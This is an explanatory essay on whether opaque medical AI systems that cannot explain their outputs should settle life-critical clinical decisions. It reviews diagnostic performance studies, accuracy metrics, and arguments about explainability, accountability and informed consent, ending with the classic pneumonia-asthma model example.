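# Life-critical medical decisions by AI systems that cannot explain themselves or be held to account

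## Opaque medical AI and the decisions handed to it

Medical AI is software trained on data such as scans, health records or ordinary text to produce a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation for a particular patient. Some programs do one job, such as predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can turn a description of almost any illness into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of doctors said they use AI in their work (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). The AMA says this share has doubled since 2023.

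Much of the use of AI in medicine is clerical. Problems arise when a system's output affects what happens to a patient and the system is opaque, meaning that the people relying on it cannot tell why it produced that output.

### From advice to decision

Delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a decision, and it comes in degrees. In the mildest form, a clinician weighs the output along with everything else. Software for this purpose is called clinical decision support, and it gives a clinician alerts, scores or recommendations about a specific patient. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that, among physicians in the AMA survey who use AI, 30% use it to create treatment plans and 17% to help with diagnosis, where the doctor still makes the final call.

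An AI system's advice in effect becomes the decision once people follow it by default, even if no rule has changed. Busy staff may stop checking the advice, or fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Families suing the US insurer UnitedHealth allege that its staff deferred in this way to an algorithm's predictions when they ended payment for nursing care. The company denies this.

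An autonomous system's decisions take effect without a clinician approving each case. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI system renews certain prescriptions this way.

A product's label doesn't reliably show whether an AI tool advises doctors or in effect decides for them. A hospital can call a tool advisory in good faith even though its doctors hardly ever overrule it. How often they overrule it is better evidence, though a low rate may also mean that the advice is good.

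### Where opacity comes from

Complexity is the best-known source of opacity. A large language model turns its input into an answer using billions of adjustable numbers. An engineer with full access can print every one and still be unable to say why the model ranked one disease above another. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, note that fluent answers from such models give little insight into where they came from or how much confidence they deserve.

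Secrecy produces the same ignorance. The formula may be as simple as a weighted sum of laboratory values, but the company that sells it treats it as a trade secret, and the hospital sees only the score.

Missing records can also make it impossible to reconstruct a decision. An investigator needs to know which version of the software ran, what data went in, what came out and who saw it. Versions change more often than people might expect. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. After 50 patients, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one because replies were taking too long. They reported the change, but a hospital that made the same switch without recording it could never establish which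 model had advised which patient.

The remedies differ too. A court or regulator can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure does little when the model is too complex to understand, and if nobody kept a log, there is none to disclose.

### Explaining an output and showing that a system works

An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, such as one patient's score. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read directly how each input changes the output, so the model itself serves as the explanation. For more complex systems, developers offer post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, such as a heat map over an X-ray.

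Language models complicate this because they will write out reasons for anything. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors who confer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes one of its test cases in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). For months a patient had suffered repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5, working without the panel, investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost free of fruit, proposed scurvy, and ordered the vitamin C test that confirmed it.

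A doctor can check every step in that chain against the patient's chart, which is valuable, but the chain does not establish that the model's computation followed the same steps. Models are very good at writing this kind of reasoning. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) graded written clinical reasoning on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 28 of 80. The marks measure how sound the written reasoning is, and sound reasoning may not accurately describe what caused the output.

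Evaluators can show that a system is reliable without looking inside it, by measuring how often it is right over many patients and finding out for which patients it fails. The results are most informative after external validation, which is testing on patients from places or periods that the developer did not use, because a model can do well on the developer's data for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. Baydili and colleagues warn that high accuracy on past records does not establish that a system is useful in diagnosis. They call for tests on new patients, separate results for subgroups, and monitoring after launch.

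A persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and a system with an excellent record may offer no explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether the record alone should satisfy a doctor.

### What accountability consists of

Someone is accountable for a decision if they must give reasons for it, can be sanctioned for it, and owe redress to anyone it harms. In ordinary medicine, a single doctor often meets all three conditions. She explains her decision to the patient, a licensing board can suspend her, and she or her insurer pays damages. But the three conditions are not always met together. A company may pay a settlement without anyone explaining what went wrong, and a board may discipline a doctor without the patient receiving any money. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, covers only redress.

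Software cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for its output. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman want that accountability to stay with the clinician. In a commentary that UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises, they describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision". They say this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.

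That condition is hard to meet. A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes is still formally accountable, and a board can punish her, but she has no reasons of her own for the decision. With an autonomous system, no doctor signs at all. epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that regulation and liability both assume a supervising human, which leaves open who is responsible when there is none.

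### Measuring accuracy

Many medical AI systems give each patient a risk score and flag those who score above a threshold. Studies often use three measures of how well the systems do this.

Sensitivity = flagged patients who have the condition ÷ all patients who have the condition

Positive predictive value = flagged patients who have the condition ÷ all flagged patients

AUC = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs, where each pair joins one patient who has the condition with one who does not

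AUC stands for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it (a tie counts as half). Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Here are ten invented patients and a system that flags every score of 50 or more:

| Patient | Risk score | Flagged | Has the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | yes | yes |
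| B | 80 | yes | no |
| C | 70 | yes | yes |
| D | 60 | yes | no |
| E | 55 | yes | no |
| F | 40 | no | no |
| G | 30 | no | no |
| H | 20 | no | yes |
| I | 10 | no | no |
| J | 5 | no | no |

Patients A, C and H have the condition, and the system flags two of them, so its sensitivity is 2/3, or 67%. It flags five people in all, so its positive predictive value is 2/5, or 40%. The AUC compares each of the three sick patients with each of the seven healthy ones, which makes 21 pairs. A outranks all seven healthy patients, C outranks six and H outranks two, so 15 of the 21 pairs are correct and the AUC is 0.71.

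Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch patient H and raise sensitivity to 100%, but the system would flag eight people to find three true cases, and its positive predictive value would fall to 38%. The AUC would stay the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

Now suppose the condition is rarer, with the same three sick patients but 70 healthy ones who have the same spread of scores as before. AUC stays the same, as does sensitivity at the original threshold. But false alarms at that threshold rise from three to 30, and positive predictive value falls to 2/32, about 6%. A vendor can therefore quote a respectable AUC for a system whose alarms are nearly all false.

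### How well AI does against physicians

Most studies that compare language models with physicians measure how often the correct diagnosis comes first or appears anywhere on the list of possible diagnoses. By that measure, the leading systems now diagnose as well as physicians or better when working from written information. Nearly all of the evidence comes from records and simulations, and very little comes from people who were ill when the systems were tested.

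The widest margin between AI and physicians comes from the most artificial setting. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. According to 凤凰网, the system got about 83% of the cases right, and physicians who were free to look things up got about 36%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists and the test was a controlled simulation. Journals publish such cases because they are baffling, so the 36% figure does not show how often family doctors are right in everyday practice.

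The gap between AI and doctors is narrower on real patient records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians the text of records from 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians graded the answers without being able to tell which came from a machine. Using only the information available on arrival, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), also used "superhuman" in its abstract, but the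 version in *Science* drops the word from both title and abstract.

These were second opinions on paper, and no patient's care depended on them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected that the press release had oversold them as emergency room decisions. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman, one of the senior authors, said that a model's diagnosing well on real data does not mean that deploying it improves care.

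MIRA, a system from Dresden, did more of the work itself by questioning the patient, ordering tests and writing treatment plans. On more than 500 real emergency cases, it reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy, against 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Another AI program played the patient, answering MIRA's questions from clinical notes. A clinician had therefore already drawn out and recorded the patient's history, which is often the hard part.

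In the Boston trial of AMIE, real patients chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent-care visit while a physician watched, ready to step in. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, though one corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's own clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of plans. The comparison was uneven, because the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and diagnoses before they saw the patient, whereas AMIE had no physical examination to draw on. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental-health complaints.

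Results on treatment conflict. Nature Asia reports that in simulated consultations over several visits, AMIE matched 21 primary care physicians overall and followed clinical guidelines more closely. In the clinic, evaluators rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had 24 AI systems write plans from the notes of 200 real visits. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) puts the average cost of the AI plans at $314 a visit, against $97 for the treating physicians' plans. The physician had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and every AI system recommended some in those visits. Part of the conflict probably comes from the scoring, since thoroughness improves a plan's score when it is judged against guidelines but lowers it when it is judged on cost.

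Pairing a doctor with AI does not reliably combine the strengths of both. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises a trial in which 82 physicians worked through complex rheumatology cases. Those with a certified AI tool took 94 seconds per case, while those with ordinary search tools took 206. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both groups, to 33.3% with the AI and 35.0% without it. On six older test cases that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues use for comparison, the language model GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and physicians with access to it had 76%.

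*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion paper in *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors, argues from such results that AI alone is likely to beat both physicians and physicians with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine, and that a human who corrects the machine will tend to worsen its results. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that they expect autonomous systems to be ready for some real tasks by 2030. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that physicians have to stay in the loop. Medical Economics notes that a few studies since 2024 found physicians equal to AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. It also notes that one co-author, Neal Khosla, runs Curai Health, an AI care company in which another co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested.

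The models in the Boston studies are already one or more generations old, so their scores probably understate what current systems can do. Poor diagnostic ability is therefore a weak objection to delegation, and getting weaker. Critics instead make three claims about opacity. The first is that unexplained recommendations hide dangerous errors, because a clinician who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation cannot notice that they are bad. The second is that nobody is answerable for harm, because the clinician, the hospital and the developer can each disclaim a decision that none of them made or can explain. The third is that deliberate manipulation is hard to notice, because a recommendation that someone has skewed for profit or out of malice looks the same as one that nobody has tampered with.

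## Must a medical AI be able to explain itself? The main arguments

Requiring medical AI to explain its recommendations is an obvious remedy if opaque systems hide errors and leave nobody answerable for harm. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have debated this requirement for years and remain divided. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications for and against it and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Two philosophers lead the opposing camps. Luciano Floridi proposed making explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside respect for autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. Alex John London holds that accuracy matters more.

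### The argument from safety

The safety case for requiring explanations rests on five premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

| | Premise | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical AI systems sometimes make recommendations that would seriously harm a patient. | Harmful errors in trials or incident reports | Almost no harmful errors across many patients of every kind |
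| 2 | A clinician who reviews each recommendation can stop some of the harmful ones. | Fewer errors reach patients when clinicians review the output | Clinicians approve nearly everything, or overrule so much good advice that results get worse |
| 3 | She can recognise a harmful recommendation only if she sees its grounds. | Clinicians catch errors when a system shows its grounds and miss them when it does not | Clinicians catch just as many errors using only the chart and their own judgement |
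| 4 | An opaque system does not show her its grounds. | True by definition, unless an added explanation can reveal them | Added explanations that correctly predict how the output changes when someone alters the input |
| 5 | No other safeguard would prevent as much harm. | Errors that trials and monitoring missed and a look at the grounds exposed | Well-tested opaque systems that harm fewer patients than explainable ones do |

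If all five claims are true, clinicians should not rely on opaque systems for decisions that can seriously harm a patient. Most of the dispute is about whether a clinician needs to see the reasons for a system's output to catch an error, and whether testing and monitoring could protect patients just as well.

BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a disagreement that could arise in any thyroid clinic. An endocrinologist examines a patient by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Because she has read the scan herself, she knows that either she or the tool is wrong, even though she knows nothing about the tool's grounds. The claim that a clinician can recognise an error only by seeing the grounds is therefore too strong.

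She has no way to resolve the disagreement. Following the tool may put the patient through a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and defend her decision, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump turns out to be cancer. If she knew which feature of the scan had triggered the flag, she could look at that feature again.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives another reason for wanting to see how a model reaches its score. A doctor often knows something that is missing from the data, and she can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score to allow for it. Suppose a patient mentions that he stopped taking his blood thinner last week. If the doctor can read the formula for his bleeding risk, she can see how much the prescription adds and subtract it. If she has only the final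 score, she doesn't know how much the drug raised it, if at all.

### Tested accuracy as a substitute for explanation

London rejects the premise that no other safeguard would do as well. Blackman and Veerapen quote his remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine, meaning that doctors often act on observed patterns without knowing what lies behind them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors are justified in prescribing such drugs because there is evidence that patients who take them do better.

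Doctors have also made serious mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

On London's view, then, a hospital should ask which system makes the fewest harmful mistakes. If it chooses a readable model that misses more cancers, some patients will die as a result. The loss could be large. Advisory Board (2026) describes a study, cited in the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in about 16% of 302.

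Blackman and Veerapen also quote a critic who calls the comparison with lithium inapt. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows what the trials tested and on whom, and she might not prescribe it if they had included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. With an opaque system, she does not know which facts about the patient produced the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data in the same way. That seems right, but only if the developer publishes who those people were. The reply therefore supports a duty to disclose the data, which a developer could meet without explaining any of the system's outputs.

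Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the appeal to tested accuracy into a theory of when a doctor may believe an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow that process. The formal version compares two probabilities:

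P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was right so far by luck)

Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence can show that its good record is more than luck:

- Developers check its answers against known solutions and real data.
- They test whether its results are merely an artefact of how they built the model.
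- They examine its past successes and failures in use.
- Experts in the field judge its methods and results.

The inequality establishes that a reliable process deserves more trust than a lucky one, but not how reliable a dosing system must be before a doctor acts on its output. Durán and Jongsma don't claim otherwise. They hold that reliability justifies believing an output, but that acting on it needs further reasons.

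A harder objection applies to both London and the reliabilists. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even a model that stays the same can fail when its surroundings change. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting, which would not stop a drug like lithium from working, left the model unable to grade many of the images.

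Explanations would not have helped much in Thailand, because staff could see that the system was failing to grade images. A local trial would have revealed the problem before launch.

Véliz and colleagues' own example is harder to answer. Imagine a system that has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps recommending surgery. Outcome monitoring is unlikely to reveal the error, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody learns that it would never have caused harm, and the unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can expose such overtreatment. A readable model could expose the error sooner, because a local doctor who saw the patient's address among the reasons for surgery could object at once. Errors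 like this are the best support for the premise that testing and monitoring are not enough.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Developers can meet a demand for explanations by using an interpretable model, which a person can read directly, or by adding post hoc explanations to an opaque one. Arguments against the second approach often do not apply to the first.

Durán and Jongsma argue that post hoc explanation only moves the problem to another program. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show how the first program read a scan. A doctor who trusts the map needs a reason to think it shows what the first program did. If the second program is also opaque, she has none, and a third program to explain the second would raise the same question. An interpretable model avoids this regress because it does not need a second program to explain it.

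Rudin similarly argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original model, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor cannot tell which. Heat maps are also limited because they show which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a map of the evidence that a photograph of a dog shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as a map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

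In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues agree that post hoc explanations are unreliable. They call the result "ersatz understanding", in which the doctor wrongly believes that she understands the system better. Changing a few pixels of an image can also produce a very different explanation, even though the image looks the same.

But Rudin draws the opposite conclusion from Babic and colleagues. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, while Babic and colleagues want regulators to stop worrying about explanations and demand good clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They note that most AI devices on the US market in 2021 had entered it by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a trial.

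Which conclusion is better depends largely on whether making a model interpretable makes it less accurate. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off a myth. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 inputs that US courts widely use to predict who will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three simple rules about age, sex and past offences had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions to COMPAS. In her own work on electrical faults in New York, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team gained far more by reading its models to find and fix mistakes in the data.

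Long lists of inputs also create more chances for error. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure. Babic and colleagues concede that simple models may do as well as complex ones on such data, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences, which have far more inputs. Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Neither side was writing about chatbots that diagnose from a written history, and the success of a three-rule model at predicting reoffending gives little reason to expect an interpretable model to match these chatbots.

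The policies Rudin suggests allow for this uncertainty. One would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. That could rule out many secret risk scores while still allowing the best diagnostic chatbots. A weaker rule would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task, so a hospital would know how much accuracy it gains by using an opaque model. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, whichever side is right about the trade-off.

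Post hoc explanations may still be useful before a system reaches patients. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who discovered that their X-ray model was picking up the word "portable" on the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine, not a disease, but hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even a post hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem.

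The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi takes a similar position. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she wants developers and auditors to use explanations to look for flaws and bias, but warns that advice that seems transparent can make users overconfident. Auditors can discard misleading explanations because they can compare thousands, whereas a doctor treating a patient sees only one. This weakens the safety argument's conclusion, because someone must check whether the AI's advice rests on bad grounds, but that person need not be the clinician.

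### Explanations as a way for doctors to learn

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency is useful even when doctors trust the system, because it lets them weigh the system's reasons as they would a colleague's. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, and changes her mind.

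She would have reached the same treatment by obeying an opaque system, but this way she has also learned something she can use for her next patient. Researchers can learn this way too. Lim and colleagues cite a model that predicted which cardiac arrest patients would benefit from an artificial heart and lung machine. It linked the outcome to creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure in the blood, and researchers then developed a new score that includes creatinine.

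Lim and colleagues count only interpretable models and highly faithful explanations as transparent, and they acknowledge that the most capable systems may have no such explanation. They conclude that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems, but that greater accuracy may outweigh that reason.

Engagement also has a cost, because a doctor who weighs a system's reasons will sometimes reject good ones. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrules. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if

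*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

In an invented example, a system is right 95% of the time, so 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A doctor who corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overrules 2% of the right ones removes 20 errors and adds 19, so her review achieves almost nothing. If the system improves to 99% and her rates stay the same, she removes four errors and adds about 20. This example treats all errors as equally harmful, but a doctor who stops a few fatal mistakes may be worth having even if she adds many trivial ones. Still, to break even on the number of errors, she must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overrule a right one when the system is 95% accurate, and 99 times as likely when it is 99% accurate. Explanations are therefore justified on safety grounds only if they make doctors much better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Explanations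 that only make doctors more willing to disagree will do harm.

A doctor's ability to spot errors may also decline with disuse. The *JAMA* essay predicts that AI will cause such deskilling, according to EMARKETER. The American College of Physicians treats deskilling as an ethical problem, according to epocrates' summary of its ethics guidance, because patients suffer when a system errs and the physician can no longer catch the mistake. The College wants autonomous AI to be rare and confined to simple, low-risk decisions. The learning that Lim and colleagues describe would slow the decline, if doctors have time for it.

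### The argument from accountability

Greater accuracy does not directly answer the second argument, because somebody must answer for even the rarest error. It has three premises.

| | Premise | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone must be able to answer for every medical decision that can seriously harm a patient. | Mainly a moral claim, but evidence that accountability makes care safer would strengthen it | Evidence that accountability makes care no safer, or only leads doctors to order needless tests, would weaken the practical case |
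| 2 | Nobody can answer for a decision without knowing its grounds. | Investigations that could not assign responsibility because nobody could reconstruct the grounds | Hospitals or companies that gave good reasons for relying on an opaque system and accepted the consequences when it failed |
| 3 | When an opaque system's output settles a decision, nobody knows its grounds. | Clinicians who followed the output and can give no reasons of their own | Clinicians who followed it and can justify the decision from the patient's chart |

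It follows that nobody can answer for such a decision, and that no opaque system should settle one.

Durán and Jongsma argue that someone can be responsible for a decision without knowing its grounds. Physicians cannot fully explain how an MRI scanner works, yet they are responsible for how they use it, including for mistakes the machine causes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a radiologist can point to the shadow on the scan that made her suspect a tumour. A diagnostic AI may output only a suspicion, with no such evidence for her to cite.

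The reasons for a system's output are different from the reasons for relying on it. A hospital might be able to say that it tested a system on its own patients, found that it made fewer mistakes than the alternatives, and checked its results every month. An investigator can examine these reasons, and a regulator can punish the hospital if they are false or careless. Someone can therefore be accountable for using an opaque system. But the hospital cannot tell a bereaved family why the system failed in this case, or whether it will fail in the same way again.

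Post hoc explanations may not fill that gap. Babic and colleagues argue that these explanations can obscure the source of a mistake because they only approximate the function that produced the decision. A modern product may also combine several opaque components, so an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each one. Babic and colleagues call the link between explainability and accountability a possible "red herring", but they accept that interpretable models make it easier to retrace a mistake. Their argument therefore weakens the case for relying on post hoc explanations but not the case for interpretable models.

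Babic and colleagues even insist on interpretable models for one kind of decision, rationing scarce treatment. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, the patients who lose out can reasonably demand to know the rules in advance. Babic and colleagues would give up some accuracy for a fair procedure in such cases. They consider diagnosis different because a more accurate answer helps the patient and takes nothing from anyone else.

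Who should be accountable is a separate problem. Rudin complains that companies profit from opaque models without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions, so they have little incentive to be careful. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association now assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. This is better than leaving all the responsibility with the doctor who signs off. But when nobody can establish why a system failed, each party can still suggest that another was at fault.

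### Owning the decision to treat

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they argue that diagnosis does not determine treatment. UVA Research News reports that they see managing a patient's care as choosing which risks that patient should accept, and they hold that no such choice has a single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied. Real patients often have several illnesses at once, difficult circumstances or different goals, so departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, but Parsons and Rodman say "someone must answer for that deviation".

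Durán and Jongsma give a supporting example in which an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Even a perfect explanation of the prediction would not show which choice is right.

Parsons and Rodman's position is therefore stricter than a demand for explanations, since it would forbid handing treatment decisions even to a fully interpretable system. But it is more lenient in another way, because a doctor can use an opaque diagnosis as one piece of evidence, reason about treatment herself and take responsibility for the result. She needs grounds for her decision, but they need not include the grounds for the machine's output.

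The *JAMA* essay conflicts with this division of labour. According to Advisory Board, it claims that AI rivals or outperforms physicians at prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, as well as at diagnosis. For Parsons and Rodman, agreement with guidelines is the wrong test, because they are concerned with patients whom guidelines fit badly. In a fair test, researchers would follow such patients for months and find out whether they got what they wanted from treatment.

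Parsons and Rodman also predict that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that one who expects to see the patient again thinks about preserving the relationship. Both claims are plausible, but these differences do not always lead to better decisions. The endocrinologist who fears liability may order a biopsy she thinks unnecessary, because nobody will blame her for following the machine. Researchers could compare the decisions of clinicians who will follow up a patient with those of clinicians who won't. If having a stake in the outcome does not improve care, the argument for ownership is purely moral.

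### The patient's claim to reasons

Lim and colleagues begin with a patient whose doctor enters her symptoms into a computer and tells her that an AI model recommends exploratory surgery. The patient asks why. Neither the doctor nor the model's designers know, but the doctor does know that the model is at least as accurate as the best doctors. The doctor seems to have failed this patient, even if the operation goes well.

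The argument behind that reaction is that patients are entitled to know the reasons for what doctors do to their bodies, so that they can accept, refuse or dispute it, and that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot give those reasons. Yet Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI becomes more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's output, so the doctor who cannot explain the surgery would be doing what her profession requires.

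To give informed consent, a patient must know what the doctors think is wrong, what her options are and how each might help or harm her. A doctor can explain all of that without knowing how the model computed its answer. According to epocrates, the American College of Physicians' guidance sets roughly this standard, with doctors expected to be able to tell patients what the system does and whether its results hold for people like them, as they already do with trial findings. Even when the system only recommends surgery, the doctor can give a reason of sorts. If 80 of every 100 patients with the same output turned out to have a tumour, the doctor can tell the patient so, as she might for a positive blood test.

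A recommendation can also contain judgements about what matters. A system might rank treatments by how long patients survive, even though the patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the threat to her autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. They want the system to list several suitable treatments and their risks for doctor and patient to discuss.

That helps, but it does not fully answer the worry of Véliz and colleagues that neither doctor nor patient can find out which judgements about pain or longevity lie behind a recommendation. The order of a ranked list can hide the same judgements. The developer chose the outcome that the system learned to predict or improve and, unlike the doctor, can disclose that choice even if nobody can explain a particular output.

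Surveys and interviews can show what patients want. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included reliability, properly trained physicians and keeping physicians in the loop. Researchers could also test whether opacity prevents informed consent by comparing how well patients understand their options after consultations with opaque systems and with interpretable ones. If patients understand their options equally well in both cases, their claim to an explanation of the output itself has to rest on respect for them. European law already gives some weight to such a claim, though Rudin points out that it is unclear whether the law requires the explanation to be accurate.

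## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A pneumonia study from the 1990s is the source of the standard example of a dangerous error that people found because they could read the model. About 11% of the hospital patients in the study died, but many of the others could probably have recovered at home on antibiotics. The researchers wanted software to estimate a new patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

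*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models built from the records of 14,199 patients at 78 US hospitals. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using 46 variables such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. One model was a neural network, which passes the variables through layers of simple calculations. It had about 600 adjustable numbers, and nobody could tell from them what it had learned. Two other models were easier to read. One was logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results, and the other was a program that learned if-then rules.

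Two decades later, Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the team, described what the rule program had learned in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

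The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about errors they had not found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had the same asthma error but let them correct it by changing one weight.

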